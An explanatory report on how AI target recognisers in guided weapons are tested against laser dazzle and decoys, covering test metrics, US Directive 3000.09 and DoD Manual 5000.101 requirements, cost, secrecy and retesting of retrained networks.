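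| False target chosen | Share of runs in which the tracker follows something else, and what it follows | Combining these runs with those in which it finds nothing |
| Recovery after the light stops | Time until the aim point returns to the original target and stays there | Counting a switch to a similar object as recovery |
| Final miss distance | Miss distance in runs where the tracker controls the steering | Reporting only an average, which a few very large misses can dominate |

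The first mistake can change the result greatly. Suppose a tracker loses the target after one second in four of ten runs and holds it through all five seconds of dazzle in the other six. Averaging only the four losses gives one second. Including the other six runs as at least five seconds each gives an average of at least 3.4 seconds.

Miss distance matters most to the user, but it does not explain why a weapon hit or missed. A weapon can hit because it homes on the laser after the recogniser has failed, or because the dazzle began too late to change its path. Neither hit shows that the recogniser resists dazzle. The tester should also define a hit before the runs begin, so that the results cannot influence the definition.

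### What American rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a developer cannot dismiss a miss by arguing that the countermeasure made the test unfair.

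The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not set a number of trials or a pass mark. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, because no finite test can ensure success against every countermeasure, but it does not specify the required level of confidence.

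The directive also makes choosing a false target more serious than missing. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the attack or ask an operator for further input. A dazzled weapon that stops its attack may therefore have behaved correctly, but one that attacks the wrong object has not. A weapon that refuses every attack would not satisfy the directive either, because it must still meet its mission objectives.

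Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this approval but not from testing. The classification can be disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

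DoD Manual 5000.101 gives more detailed rules for operational tests. Testers have to reserve independent data that share no examples with the training set, and keep them from the developers. The data should include unfamiliar cases and allow for erroneous inputs. Test plans have to identify and prioritise conditions that might push the system outside its expected limits. Testers have to combine real equipment with simulation to explore how the system fails.

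Under the manual, evaluation of the AI model "may include" performance under adversarial attack. Tests of survivability and lethality, however, must include evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the system or make it produce inaccurate results. Dazzle appears to fit that definition, but a program could meet the requirement with another form of evasion. An acceptance plan should therefore name dazzle, flares and decoys.

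These rules apply only to the US armed forces, and they may soon change. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

### Cost and secrecy

Running hundreds of trials per condition is expensive, and someone has to check the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts in 2025 reduced the Pentagon test office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

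Good planning can reduce the cost of testing. The tester can begin with the condition most likely to cause failure and stop as soon as the weapon can no longer pass. If a recogniser succeeds in only half of the dazzled runs, a test that allows four failures will end at the fifth, after ten runs on average. Testers can also find problems on paper before expensive runs begin. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hazard analysis that uncovered 50 more safety-critical issues before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, and the team made 49 changes to its test procedures as a result.

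None of this makes up for too few physical runs. If the budget allows only 20, the armed force can accept the weapon for fewer conditions. The guidebook supports this through task-based certification, in which a system qualifies for specific tasks as evidence accumulates. For example, an armed force could approve a seeker only for use against targets without dazzlers.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a report that lists the exact conditions under which a recogniser fails would help an opponent. The Department of Defense manual on simulations requires reports to be protected if they reveal vulnerabilities an adversary could exploit. Armed forces could still publish the test method, the number of runs and the definitions of success while keeping the failure conditions secret. Outsiders could then judge how much evidence supports a claimed success rate.

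Even general results are becoming harder to obtain in the United States. The Pentagon's test office removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress objected in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). That office had published the CIRCM test summaries. Independent testers with security clearances can still examine secret results, but the public has to rely on their judgement.

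### New threats and retrained networks

An acceptance test covers only the countermeasures the tester included. A laser in a new waveband or a new kind of decoy can make the results obsolete without any change to the weapon. Under the Department of Defense directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. The armed services must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings require more tests.

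Monitoring works only if someone notices the change, for example in video sent back during an attack. Testers can then recreate the new conditions and add them to the reserved data. Until they do, the acceptance statement should list the tested conditions and be limited to them.

If a network is retrained, 59 successful trials of the old version do not establish how the new one will perform. TNO's tests with hidden pixels showed that further training can change how a network copes with lost pixels, so an update that improves recognition in general could still make a seeker more vulnerable to glare.

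The directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. It also requires appropriate testing of later changes, in particular to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. DoD Manual 5000.101 adds that test plans must specify how testers will recheck retrained models. It is hard to update models quickly and still test them thoroughly, especially in wartime.

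A graded retest is a reasonable compromise. Software can run every new version of the network on all the stored frames, with the previous version and the classical tracker as controls. Simulated engagements then repeat each countermeasure condition, with a new search for failures because the boundary between success and failure may have moved. A few physical runs check the simulation wherever the new network behaves differently from the old one. If the sensor and optics have not changed, the earlier glare measurements remain valid.

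Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If each of ten unacceptable versions has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is 40%. Developers may also learn from the results how to pass a fixed test, even if they never see its images. The manual calls for the independent test data to grow over time, which helps prevent this. To reduce the risk of a bad version passing by chance, the armed force can require a longer test after each rejection and keep a record of every failed attempt.
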